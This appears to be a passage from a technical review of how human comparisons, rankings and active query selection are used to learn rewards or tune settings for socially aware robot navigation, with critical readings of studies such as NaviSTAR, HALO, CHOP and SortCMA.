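Splitting the scores by distance complicates the comparison, because whether someone ended up close to the robot depended partly on how the robot drove. The "close" scores for a polite policy and a pushy one therefore come from different kinds of encounter. The sample was also small, and the participants were young. The researchers made the robot halt on sharp turns, which may have hurt SARL most.

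### Better reward or better network?

*NaviSTAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept FAPL's training procedure but replaced the network that processes information about the crowd. The new network represents the robot and the pedestrians as nodes in a graph. One transformer estimates how much each person matters to every other at a single moment. A second relates each person's current movement to their earlier movement. A third combines their results, and a final stage turns them into a velocity for the robot.

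More than ten human supervisors made 5,000 comparisons for training. One printed formula sets the label according to the reward model's own prediction, which would train the model on its own predictions. The accompanying text says that supervisors made the choice, so the formula is probably a notation error.

NaviSTAR's experiment is more informative than FAPL's because it varies the network and the reward separately. NaviSTAR trained both its new transformer and SRNN, the network by Liu and colleagues, with a hand-written reward and, separately, with human comparisons. It left out FAPL itself because FAPL's network resembles the SRNN version trained on comparisons. A program gave each method a "social score" of up to 100 over 500 runs, which weighted travel time at 0.35 and keeping a comfortable distance at 0.65, and subtracted a penalty for failures.

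| Network and training | 10 people | 15 people | 20 people | 90-degree view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRNN, hand-written reward | 87.1 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 80.4 |
| SRNN, human comparisons | 95.7 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| Transformer, hand-written reward | 99.2 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 85.1 |
| Transformer, human comparisons (NaviSTAR) | 98.9 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 91.7 |

In three tests, human comparisons added 9 to 10 points to the older network, SRNN. They helped the transformer much less, with results ranging from a loss of 0.3 points with ten pedestrians to a gain of 3.1 with fifteen. Switching from SRNN to the transformer while keeping the hand-written reward added 11 to 13 points in the same tests. A better network therefore helped at least as much as better feedback, except when the robot had a narrow view. In that case, human comparisons added 8.9 points to SRNN and 6.6 to the transformer, while switching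 networks alone added 4.7. The effect of the feedback can't be fully separated from that of the learning algorithm, because the versions trained on comparisons used soft actor-critic and the others used PPO.

The score is also somewhat suspect. As printed, the formula divides the number of successful runs by the number of runs with an uncomfortable stretch, so a robot that rarely came too close would score far below zero. The published figures must therefore come from a different version of the formula.

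The social score also reverses the ranking of the older methods in the FAPL paper, which came from the same laboratory. With a 90-degree view and ten pedestrians, SARL did best on FAPL's discomfort measure, followed by CADRL and then RGL. In *NaviSTAR*, with the same view, RGL scored 76.5, CADRL 62.7 and SARL 31.3. The two measures differ, since the social score also includes speed and failures, but a claim that one method is "more socially aware" still depends a great deal on who designed the measure.

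Eight people, one woman and seven men, then encountered the four versions in the table on a physical robot with an 86-degree field of view. The researchers added each person's comfort and naturalness scores and multiplied the sum by ten, for a range of 20 to 100. NaviSTAR averaged 93, SRNN with human comparisons 89, the transformer with the hand-written reward 86, and plain SRNN 80. The seven-point gap between the two transformers is about a third of a point on each five-point question.

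Eight people are too few to confirm a difference that small. But the order matches the narrow-view simulation, and this is the only one of these early trials in which people beside a robot judged hand-written and learned rewards on the same network.

### Learning a reward from camera images

The simulators behind FAPL and NaviSTAR give the robot the exact position of every person in view. HALO (2025) instead uses camera images recorded in the real world. Seneviratne and colleagues took most of them from SCAND, a collection of recordings in which a person steers a wheeled or legged robot around a university campus. They labelled 25 of its 139 scenes, or about 107,000 frames. Nearly all the driving in SCAND is successful, so they added about 33,000 frames of their own from 116 scenes. Around 100 of those scenes are short recordings in which the robot would have collided with something or behaved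 unsafely in another way if it had continued.

For each frame, an annotator answers five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down, or speed up, and whether it is in immediate danger or behaving badly. The annotator can carry the previous answers forward as long as nothing important changes. The paper does not state how many people annotated the frames or how closely they agreed.

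A program turns the answers into a ranking of 25 actions, which combine five speeds with five rates of turning. An action scores lower the further it is from what the human operator did. If the annotator indicates that the robot could go left but not right, left turns get at least 95% of the weight and right turns share the rest. The operator's action ranks first unless the annotator flags danger, in which case a corrective action, typically slower and with a sharp turn, replaces it.

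HALO's annotators mostly decide what ranks below the demonstrated action. They can overrule the operator by flagging a frame, but they never compare the operator's choice with a specific alternative. HALO is therefore a hybrid of learning from preferences and learning from demonstrations, and it is closer to learning from demonstrations than FAPL is.

The reward model scores a candidate action using an image. DINOv2, a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed, divides the image into 256 patches and represents each one numerically. HALO then projects the path the action would follow onto the image, and a small trained network uses this projection to set how much each patch contributes to the score. A final network computes the score from the weighted patches. Two actions can therefore get different scores from the same image, for example if one leads into a pedestrian and the other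 past them.

This reward does not depend on where the robot is going, so Seneviratne and colleagues added hand-written terms for the distance and heading to the goal, and set the weight of the learned part by hand. They used the combined reward to train policies from recorded data with IQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, and to guide DWA, a conventional planner that simulates many short movements and picks the one that scores best.

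Each method was tested on a wheeled robot ten times in each of three places. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without a collision. VANP, a camera-based comparison method, learned its visual features from recorded images and actions.

| Method | Outdoor crossing | Outdoors in low light | Corridor with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA with a laser scanner | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| DWA with HALO | 70% | 70% | 40% |
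| VANP | 60% | 60% | not reported |
| IQL, hand-written reward | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| IQL with HALO | 80% | 90% | 80% |

The fairest test of the reward is to compare the two IQL rows. The policy trained with HALO succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, and the one trained with a hand-written reward succeeded in 6, even though the hand-written reward used laser measurements of obstacles. This is a large difference for a robotics study of this size, but it depends heavily on the learning algorithm. With TD3+BC, which keeps the policy closer to the recorded actions, the policy trained with HALO succeeded in only 10%, 70% and 10% of runs. DWA's failure in the corridor is little evidence about its social behaviour, since its laser scanner did not detect the glass.

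Seneviratne and colleagues' closest measure of social behaviour is the *Fréchet distance* between the robot's path and a human operator's; they did not ask passers-by what they thought. This distance is roughly the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, with neither turning back. At the outdoor crossing, it was 0.89 m for DWA with HALO and 1.68 m for plain DWA.

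In low light the order reversed, with 1.57 m for DWA with HALO and 0.68 m for plain DWA. Yet the researchers describe the HALO version as more considerate, because it left a wide margin around pedestrians while plain DWA headed straight for the goal. Measuring resemblance to one demonstration can therefore penalise behaviour that the reward was meant to encourage.

Seneviratne and colleagues report several weaknesses. One saved version of the model might do well outdoors while another was better at avoiding people indoors, and they could not tell which was which until they ran them. The robot sometimes steered round an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle had left the camera's view. It also failed to account properly for its own width, which they attributed to training on recordings from robots of several sizes.

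### When the recorded path can lose

*CHOP*, a 2026 successor from the same university, drops the rule that the operator's choice comes first. Annotators see four candidate paths drawn on a single camera image: the recorded path, two copies of it rotated to the left and right, and a longer or shorter path towards whichever side the annotator favours. They compare the four in pairs, and the recorded path can lose. Eight annotators covered 187,920 images, producing about 1.13 million comparisons.

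The *CHOP* reward model also scores a path from a picture, but it learns directly from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. In 83% of comparisons from recordings it had not seen, it gave the higher score to the path people preferred. Six comparisons of four similar paths on one image overlap a good deal, so the total number of comparisons overstates how many separate situations people judged. The dataset is still far broader than FAPL's 1,500 answers.

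Some recent work does not get its labels from people. In *SPLC*, Chen and colleagues generate them by rule, arguing that human labels are expensive and raters subjective. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses a simulated rater with a known reward, which makes it possible to check how well the algorithm recovers that reward.

*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets human judgements from interventions instead of asking people to compare clips. A person supervises a robot on a real pavement and takes over when it does something unsafe or inappropriate. The algorithm treats each takeover as a comparison in which the human's correction is preferred to the robot's plan, and adjusts the policy directly, without fitting a reward model. Like *CHOP*, the method starts with a policy that has already learned to navigate from recordings.

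## Can human judgements tune a robot that already navigates?

FAPL's raters had to teach a robot nearly everything, including not to run into people. But a hospital may already have a robot that navigates without accidents and only want it to bother people less. Navigation software has settings that affect this, such as top speed or the weight given to keeping away from people. Human judgements can help choose those settings, which is a far smaller problem than learning a reward for every state and action.

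An engineer could also use an optimiser, a program that tries many settings and keeps those that score best. But someone has to write the scoring formula, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out that this sometimes just moves the manual tuning from the controller to the formula. With comparisons, a person's choices replace the formula.

### One policy for many settings

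In a classical planner, a new setting takes effect at once. With a policy trained by reinforcement learning, changing a penalty in the reward normally means training the network again. *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (Choi, Dance and colleagues at NAVER LABS, 2020) avoids this retraining by making the settings part of the policy's input. Its test case was a robot delivering drinks in a café. The table shows the seven settings, the allowed range for each, and the value reached after 100 human comparisons.

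| Setting | Range | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a collision or emergency stop | −1 to 0 | −0.91 |
| Shortest acceptable time to collision with another agent | 0 to 4 s | 3.53 s |
| Reward for going below that time | −1 to 0 | −0.99 |
| Top speed | 0.33 to 1.2 m/s | 1.04 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0.5 to 2 m/s² | 0.45 m/s² |
| Top turning speed | 0.33 to 1.2 rad/s | 0.38 rad/s |
| Turning acceleration | 0.25π to π rad/s² | 0.97π rad/s² |

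(The chosen acceleration lies slightly outside the printed range, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.)

Ten simulated robots trained in the same maze. At the start of each episode, every robot drew its own random values from these ranges, and the simulator used them to calculate that robot's reward. A heavy penalty for close encounters gave a robot reason to keep its distance from the others, while a robot with no penalty could keep going. A single network could learn both styles because its input included the robot's current values. A separate rule stopped any robot less than a second from a collision, regardless of its values.

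Choi and colleagues compared the adaptable policy with nine specialist policies, each trained equally long for one fixed combination of settings, in three simulated environments. The adaptable policy earned more reward in 12 of the 27 tests and averaged 181 points against the specialists' 175. Individual gaps ran as high as 121 points in its favour and 90 against, so the results are noisy, but they show no large overall loss of performance from making the policy adaptable.

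### A search with 100 questions

The next step was to find settings that people liked. Choi and colleagues also used the Bradley–Terry model, but with a function $f$ that gives a single score to a whole combination of settings. This function is a small *Bayesian* neural network, which has a probability distribution for each of its internal weights instead of a single number. Running it 50 times with different draws from those distributions gives an average score $\mu$ for a combination and a spread $\sigma$ that indicates how uncertain the score is. The search then goes as follows:

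1. The algorithm draws ten combinations at random.
2. For each of ten queries, it picks one combination from the ten with the highest $\mu$ and another from the ten with the highest $\mu+\sigma$. It runs the policy with both in the same environment, and a person chooses the better run.
3. It trains $f$ on all the answers so far.
4. It draws 3,500 new combinations, adds the ten with the highest $\mu+\sigma$ to its candidates, and returns to step 2.

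Adding the spread to the average lets the algorithm try combinations whose scores are uncertain. A combination with an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2 totals 1.2. Another with an average of 0.7 and a spread of 0.8 totals 1.5, so the algorithm tries it first even though its expected score is lower. After ten rounds, the algorithm returns the combination with the highest average.

Three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers answered the 100 queries. Beforehand, they agreed that a café robot should move at about walking pace, avoid changing direction too often, and keep enough distance from people. They then watched simulated runs in which ten robots with identical settings shared the café. They found it hard to judge speed and closeness from the simulation, so they also saw numbers, including the shortest time to collision and running totals for progress and safety. Their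 answers may therefore partly reflect the study's own scoring formulas.

The chosen settings fit what the group had agreed on. The robot drives fairly fast, turns at no more than about 22 degrees per second, and receives a heavy penalty for coming within 3.5 seconds of a collision.

In 30 further comparisons in simulation, the same five people preferred these settings to random ones 27 times. They also watched videos of a physical robot in a real café, this time without the extra numbers, and preferred the chosen settings in 28 of 30 pairs. The margins are convincing, but random settings are a weak baseline, since some of them barely penalise a robot for rushing at people. The researchers did not compare the chosen settings with an engineer's best guess. They had also tuned the robot to the preferences of the same five people who judged it.

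Dance and Choi (2020) list several practical advantages in a plain-language account of the work. A top speed in the settings is a hard limit, whereas a reward can only discourage speeding. Raters do not have to wait for a policy to retrain between rounds. The robot can also change settings during a shift, for instance between carrying full cups to customers and taking dirty ones back to the kitchen. They acknowledge that their model does not account for differences between participants.

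### Sorting instead of scoring

Choi and colleagues still fitted a function to people's answers, although it scored settings instead of actions. Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023) fitted no such function in *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*. They argued that complex preferences may be too hard to model, and that Bayesian searches need sensible bounds and can struggle with many parameters and few answers.

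Their method, SortCMA, tuned a classical navigation algorithm called *social forces*, in which the goal pulls on the robot while people and obstacles push it away. Twelve parameters control the details. SortCMA describes its current guess about good parameters by a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud in twelve dimensions, and draws a generation of $\lambda$ candidates from it:

$$x_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal N(0, C), \qquad k = 1,\dots,\lambda.$$

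Here $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $C$ describes its shape, and $\sigma$ is now the overall step size. The robot drives once with each candidate. A standard sorting program then puts the candidates in order, but wherever it would normally compare two numbers, it shows a person two videos and asks which is better. The candidate in place $k$ gets the weight

$$w_k = \ln\frac{\lambda+1}{2} - \ln k.$$

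With 11 candidates, the usual number for 12 parameters, the best gets a weight of 1.79, the second 1.10, the sixth 0 and the last −0.61. CMA-ES, an established optimiser, uses these weights to update the cloud. The centre moves towards the best candidates, and the cloud stretches in directions that led to improvement. If the best candidates tend to combine a weak pull from the goal with a strong push from people, more of the next generation will too. Once satisfied, the user compares the best candidates from each generation and chooses the final one.

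Because SortCMA uses only the order of the candidates, it avoids the problems of scale and offset that come with a fitted reward. It also tolerates mistakes, and still approached the solution on four standard mathematical test problems when a program reversed some of the answers at random. The largest errors often came from the final round, where a wrong answer can discard the best candidate.

Sorting 11 candidates typically takes 25 or more comparisons, so the 165 trajectories that Keselman and colleagues used for each scene would require nearly 400. When two trajectories looked alike, the user could leave the decision to a hand-written formula, and in later generations this happened almost half the time. SortCMA therefore still depends partly on engineers' formulas.

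### Four crowds, two verdicts

Keselman and colleagues tested SortCMA in SocNavBench, a simulator that replays the recorded paths of real pedestrians. They chose four crowded scenes and wrote down a goal for each before tuning. In Hotel, the robot was to wait before crossing and go behind people when possible. In Zara, it was to follow the crowd and then wait before crossing. In ETH, it was to use the inner lane without hitting anyone, and in Univ, it was to get through the crowd safely. During tuning, they picked whichever trajectory in each pair came closer to the goal. Tuning took three generations in Zara and about seven in the other scenes.

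For comparison, they set the same twelve parameters in three other ways. "Default" used the simulator's own values, which were based on a study of how pedestrians move. "Metric" optimised a formula combining six measures, including travel time and distance to pedestrians. "PrefGP" fitted a reward to human comparisons, using a query-selection method from the Gaussian-process work of Bıyık and colleagues.

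They recruited 150 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific and analysed the answers of 113, after excluding those who failed an attention check, took over an hour or did not watch every video to the end. Participants first watched one robot at a time, with collisions marked, and rated on a seven-point scale how competent it seemed and how wary they were of it. They then watched all four robots together in one video, with collisions unmarked, and ranked them by how they thought robots should move.

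When collisions were marked, SortCMA always came first, alone in Hotel and Univ and tied with another method in Zara and ETH. The rankings gave different results, and the table shows how often people ranked SortCMA above each alternative.

| Scene | Above default | Above metric | Above PrefGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 77% | 45% | 87% |
| Zara | 81% | 68% | 91% |
| Univ | 31% | 27% | 55% |
| ETH | 19% | 27% | 64% |

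(With 113 raters, the 45% and the 55% are too close to half to show a preference either way.)

In Univ, the settings with the best ratings lost to the default in 69% of rankings. The unmarked collisions are a plausible cause, because the goals for Univ and ETH were largely about not hitting people, and raters could not easily see that advantage in the second video. But the second task also differed in showing four robots at once and forcing people to rank them. The Zara results call for similar caution, because the ratings had hardly separated the methods while the rankings clearly favoured SortCMA.

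The raters may also have wanted something different from the researchers, who had tuned each robot to a goal of their own. Keselman and colleagues accept that their tuned preferences do not match those of the people they surveyed. They also tuned and tested each set of parameters on the same recorded crowd. A robot that waits for the right moment in one recording may wait too long or too little in another, and the study doesn't test this. When they shuffled the four scenes during tuning to find one set of parameters for all of them, costs fell about as much as with separate tuning, but a formula made those judgements instead of people.

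They checked whether a fitted reward would have worked just as well. They fitted a linear reward to the choices made during SortCMA's search and looked for the parameters that scored best. This reward scores a trajectory by a weighted sum of the simulator's measures. In the scene they illustrate, the robot with those parameters never reached its goal, and they report similar behaviour in the other scenes. Tien and colleagues' robot arms failed in much the same way.

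However, a weighted sum of ready-made measures is a crude model, so this is weak evidence against neural reward models like FAPL's. This crudeness also helps to explain PrefGP's poor results, because its final reward was linear too, despite the name. We can therefore learn little from those results about Gaussian-process rewards.

### Keeping the engineer's goal separate

Training a robot to please its raters can make it stop pursuing its goal, which is one reason to have an engineer write part of the reward. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) first train a policy on a hand-written baseline reward. They then ask people to compare pairs of trajectories, and fit a second reward to the answers. Because the robot can already do its job, raters can concentrate on how it does it. The researchers used preferences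 from a user study to train a policy for social navigation.

*Residual Reward Models*, discussed above, adds a learned correction to the designer's reward to get a single number. Marta and colleagues treat the two as separate objectives and look for policies that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Suppose policy A arrives in 20 seconds with a comfort score of 3, B takes 25 seconds and scores 5, and C takes 26 seconds and scores 4. C is ruled out because it is slower and less comfortable than B. A and B are both Pareto optimal, so the choice depends on how much the extra five seconds matter to whoever runs the robot.

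Marta (2025), in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, argues that a single reward cannot capture most human goals. This seems too strong in general, since a sufficiently flexible reward can include several concerns and the trade-offs between them. But those trade-offs are hard to change once a policy has been trained on the reward, so a hospital that wants quicker deliveries at night would need a new reward and a new policy.

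### Weights that users can change

de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, trained a single policy that leaves this trade-off open. As in the NAVER system, the policy receives the current weights as input. The difference is that it learns to predict the future reward for each objective separately, instead of only the total.

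Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions always carry full weight. The user can divide the remaining weight among keeping away from a person, saving time, and imitating a demonstrated style of driving. The distance objective, for example, gives no penalty beyond 2 m from the person, a penalty of 3.5 points per step at 1 m, and 10 points at 0.3 m. The demonstrated style was a scripted path that circled the person at 1 m, which deliberately conflicts with the other two objectives. To turn it into a reward, a program added growing amounts of noise to copies of the path and ranked the less noisy copies higher.

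In simulation, the robot reached its goal without a collision under all 33 weightings tested. With all the adjustable weight on distance, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 m, compared with 0.64 m for a policy trained only to reach the goal and avoid collisions. The policy also worked on two physical robots, although it followed the weights less closely when the person was walking, which never happened in training. The tests show that the weights change the robot's behaviour, but not whether people would like the result, because no human raters took part.

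Few passers-by know whether they want a robot's distance weight to be 0.6 or 0.8, so Hwang and colleagues' Promptable Behaviors infers such weights from demonstrations, comparisons or instructions. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), people say what they want in ordinary language. One AI model describes what the robot's camera sees, including the type of room, the lighting and whether anyone is present. A second model turns the user's request into a written rule for that situation, such as keeping well clear of people in the kitchen, and stores it where the user can read and edit it. A third step looks up the rules that apply and sets four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, speed, distance to people and distance to objects.

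In one study, 24 people each looked at pictures of rooms and described how a robot should drive there. They rated the resulting rules highly, and those written by the better of two language models averaged 6.35 out of 7 for interpretability. But the robot did not drive with these rules during the study, so the ratings show only that participants approved of how the system interpreted their descriptions, not of how the robot would drive.

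In separate runs with a physical robot, five per condition, asking for maximum distance from people raised the average distance from 1.01 to 1.25 m in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 m in a kitchen, and from 0.94 to 1.23 m in a supermarket.

In the kitchen, asking for efficiency shortened the path from 3.26 to 2.96 m, but average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. At those averages, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14, which would surprise a user who had asked for efficiency. The language model sets all four weights at once, so one of the other weights may have slowed the robot.

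The system is also slow to respond to changes. Describing the scene and setting new weights together took about 13 seconds. A robot moving at 0.2 m/s covers 2.6 m in that time, which is more than the whole baseline route in the supermarket. The navigation policy keeps running, so the robot still avoids collisions, but it may have passed someone before it starts to give them more room. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the weights may also change unexpectedly if a model reports a person who isn't there or misses one who is.

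*Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) uses language to adjust a conventional planner instead of a learned policy. The planner repeatedly looks a short way ahead and chooses the movement with the lowest weighted sum of costs. A language model rates the importance of each cost from 0 to 10, and the system divides each rating by their average to get the weights, so ratings of 9, 3 and 3 become 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. If no existing cost fits the request, as with "follow the closest human", the language model writes the code for a new one. The rules against collisions stay fixed. Six instructions were tested ten times each. The language model set suitable weights every time for five of them, and eight times for "be smoother".

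### What a handful of settings can express

Tuning can only choose among behaviours that the settings allow. If people dislike it when the NAVER robot drives between two people who are talking, the search can only make the robot more cautious around everyone, because none of its seven settings refers to conversations. A reward model could learn the specific rule, as long as its inputs show who is talking. De Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge the same restriction in their system, where users can change how much the demonstrated style counts but need to retrain the policy to change the style itself.

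Settings can still produce behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. The social-forces algorithm has no parameter for going behind people, yet Keselman and colleagues found a combination of settings that had this effect in one scene.

A fixed set of planner settings also has to serve every situation the robot meets. *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the robot switch between seven sets. A person watches it drive and gives simple feedback such as "good job" or "bad job", and a network learns which set will earn the best feedback in the current surroundings. One set limits the robot to 0.26 m/s and suits tight spaces, while another allows 1.91 m/s in the open. The method usually failed to learn unless some of the sets were already reasonable, and the tests used obstacle courses rather than crowds.

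A subtler limit of adjustable weights is that adding up the objectives can rule out some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot can drive in three ways, each scored for speed and comfort. A brisk style gets 10 and 0, a timid one gets 0 and 10, and a compromise gets 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, the compromise always totals 4, while at least one of the other styles totals 5 or more. No choice of weights will select the compromise, even if most people would prefer it. A reward model fitted directly to people's judgements of whole trajectories could rank it highest, as long as the model is not a weighted sum of the same two scores.

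Training on a learned reward is therefore more expressive, but it takes more work to revise. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) collected comparisons through three kinds of display and had to fit three rewards and train three policies to compare the effects of the answers. With an adaptable policy, the researchers could have searched for three combinations of settings instead.

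Raters' mistakes can also do less damage when the robot's safety limits aren't learned from their answers. FAPL's robot depends on raters to discourage collisions. The NAVER search could in principle have reduced the collision penalty to zero, but the emergency stop would still have worked.

None of these studies asked people to compare a tuned robot with one trained on a neural reward model fitted to the same answers. Keselman and colleagues come closest, but they fitted a linear reward and used it to choose parameters for the same social-forces algorithm instead of training a new policy.

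## Which trajectories should people be asked to compare?

A simulator can record hundreds of trajectories overnight, but people compare them slowly. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, each participant spent about an hour making 75 comparisons and filling in questionnaires. A set of 500 trajectories contains 124,750 pairs, so raters will see only a small fraction of them.

Drawing pairs at random is easiest, but almost nothing happens in many of those pairs. When Bıyık and colleagues generated car trajectories from random controls, most showed the car moving slightly forward and back. In a hospital corridor, most short segments would show a robot driving straight ahead with nobody near it.

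Other random pairs have an obvious answer. Once a reward model has learned that raters dislike collisions, another pair in which only one robot crashes adds very little information. If the model correctly assigns 99% probability to one answer, the rater's answer provides 0.08 bits on average. It takes about a dozen such answers to provide one bit, the most that a single answer can provide.

Active query selection scores many candidate pairs and shows the rater only those that score highest. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

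### Four ways to score a pair

After a few answers, many different rewards still fit the data. Let $w$ stand for one of these candidate rewards and $P_w$ for the probability, according to that reward, that the rater prefers A to B. Let $\bar P$ be the average of $P_w$ over all the candidates, with more weight on the more plausible ones. The *binary entropy*

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

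measures how uncertain a yes-or-no answer is. It equals 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, 0.47 bits when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the answer is certain.

*Maximum predicted uncertainty* chooses the pair with the highest $h(\bar P)$, the pair whose predicted preference probability is closest to 50%. A single reward model is enough, because its prediction can serve as $\bar P$. FAPL used this method.

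*Disagreement* needs several reward models. Christiano and colleagues had each of their models predict the answer to a large number of pairs, then chose the pairs on which the predictions varied most. With $K$ models, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(P_k-\bar P)^2.$$

Sadigh and colleagues introduced *volume removal* in 2017. The candidate rewards fill a volume, and each answer shrinks the parts where that answer was unlikely. If the rater chooses A, a fraction $\bar P$ of the volume remains. If the rater chooses B, $1-\bar P$ remains. The rule picks the pair that removes the most volume in the worse of the two cases, so under the Bradley–Terry model the score is $\min(\bar P,\,1-\bar P)$.

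*Expected information gain* subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the rater's reward:

$$I = h(\bar P) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[h(P_w)\big].$$

The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer. The second is low when a rater who held any one of the candidate rewards would answer confidently. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the second term also favours questions that people find easy. In practice, a program draws a large sample of candidate rewards from the current belief and averages over them.

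### Two hypotheses about one user

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two descriptions of its user, "wants distance" and "wants speed". The table shows four pairs of drives it could ask about and the score each rule gives each pair. The second and third columns show how likely each kind of user is to choose the first drive.

| Pair | "Wants distance" | "Wants speed" | Uncertainty | Volume removal | Disagreement | Information gain |
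|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and slow, or close and fast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.53 |
| Two nearly identical drives | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly wider, or slightly faster | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| Much wider and a little faster, or the reverse | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.029 | 0.17 |

For the first pair, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. For either kind of user, the answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the user chooses the wide, slow drive, the probability of "wants distance" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the robot's uncertainty about the user falls from 1 bit to 0.47. A second answer of the same kind would raise the probability to 0.99.

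The average prediction for the second pair is also 0.5, but this time because both kinds of user would be guessing. The probability of "wants distance" therefore stays at 0.5 whichever trajectory the user picks.

Maximum uncertainty and volume removal score these two pairs equally. Disagreement ranks the third pair above the fourth, and information gain does the reverse. The fourth pair is more informative because someone who wants distance would almost never choose its closer, slower drive, so that choice would cut the probability of "wants distance" from 50% to 3%.

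Selecting pairs by uncertainty alone, as FAPL does, can waste raters' time. A reward model may predict a 0.5 probability that people prefer one clip to the other because it has not yet learned what they think of a manoeuvre, or because both clips show the same thing. A rater's answer is useful only in the first case. FAPL let raters call a tie, so they didn't have to invent a preference, but they still spent half a minute watching the two clips.

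Volume removal has the same weakness in an extreme form. Bıyık and colleagues note that it can produce a query that compares a trajectory with itself. They prove that their information-gain score gives such a query zero, the lowest possible value.

They also compared choosing pairs by information gain with choosing them at random in two simulations, one of a car and one of a robot that throws an object into a basket. A simulated rater answered according to a known reward, with some noise, and they repeated each experiment five times with different rewards. Both reward models were Gaussian processes, so only the choice of pairs differed. In both simulations, the model trained on pairs chosen by information gain predicted unseen answers better after the same number of queries.

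Active selection does not always help. Christiano and colleagues call their disagreement rule a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it led to worse performance than random selection did.

### When the robot is confidently wrong

Information gain depends on the robot's current belief, which can be wrong. If the robot is already 99% sure that its user wants speed, the expected gain from the first pair in the table falls from 0.53 to 0.02 bits. If the user actually wants distance, this pair is still the best question to ask, but the robot expects to learn almost nothing from it.

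Demonstrations can create this kind of false confidence. In an example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee, steering carefully round a laptop but giving little thought to how close the arm comes to someone nearby. A standard method still derives a belief about that distance from the demonstrations, and must then use its first queries to correct it.

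Merker and colleagues use an existing technique to detect which features the demonstrations covered poorly, and a language model to classify which features are irrelevant to the task. They keep the robot's belief about the laptop, erase its belief about distance to the person, and assume that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter. The pairs chosen for information gain then differ mainly in distance to the person. The robot also tells the user what it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that.

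In simulation, the corrected belief improved on standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the user's reward, and the two worked better together than alone.

These were robot-arm tasks, but a person steering a robot down a corridor may well focus on the goal without considering how closely the robot passes people. The explanations are risky because the method assumes that users will consider only the features they mention. If someone rejects a drive for another reason, the robot will learn the wrong preference about distance.

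### Answers that change what the robot does

A query can reveal a lot about the reward without improving the robot's behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues) criticises choosing queries by information gain because the goal is then to identify every parameter of the reward, even though many settings lead to the same behaviour. For example, if a robot always stays at least a metre away from people, learning whether they find 10 cm much worse than 20 cm would do little to improve its behaviour.

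Hu, Li and colleagues found that queries that improve the overall quality of the reward model do not necessarily improve the policy, a related problem they call query-policy misalignment. *Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, which introduces the PoLiCER method, attributes some of these failures to old clips. Many selection rules choose clips from earlier in training that show behaviour the robot has since abandoned.

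FAPL's stored clips could cause the same difficulty. A robot that has learned to pass people smoothly gains little from a comparison between two of its early collisions. PoLiCER therefore favours clips that the robot's current policy would likely produce. *DUO* does the same, and adds a measure of the reward model's uncertainty and a filter that keeps the queries varied.

Some old clips are still worth keeping, because if raters see only polite driving, they can't indicate how bad a collision is, and later changes to the reward could make collisions attractive again. Designers can avoid this by keeping a fixed collision penalty or deliberately including a few bad clips.

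Sometimes a few answers are needed only to identify what kind of user the robot has. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes each user by a short list of hidden numbers, which it infers from that user's answers. It picks the set of questions whose answers should reveal the most about those numbers, then adapts the policy to the numbers it infers. The two-hypothesis example is a simple case of this, with one hidden number that has two possible values.

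### Creating a revealing pair

The selection rules above can only choose from existing clips. If the robot has never driven wide and slowly, no rule can select the first pair in the table. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates new trajectories for its questions. It draws many candidate rewards from its current belief, keeps a varied subset, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and asks people to compare the pair with the highest gain. In the earlier example, they would compare the best drive for someone who wants distance with the best drive for someone who wants speed.

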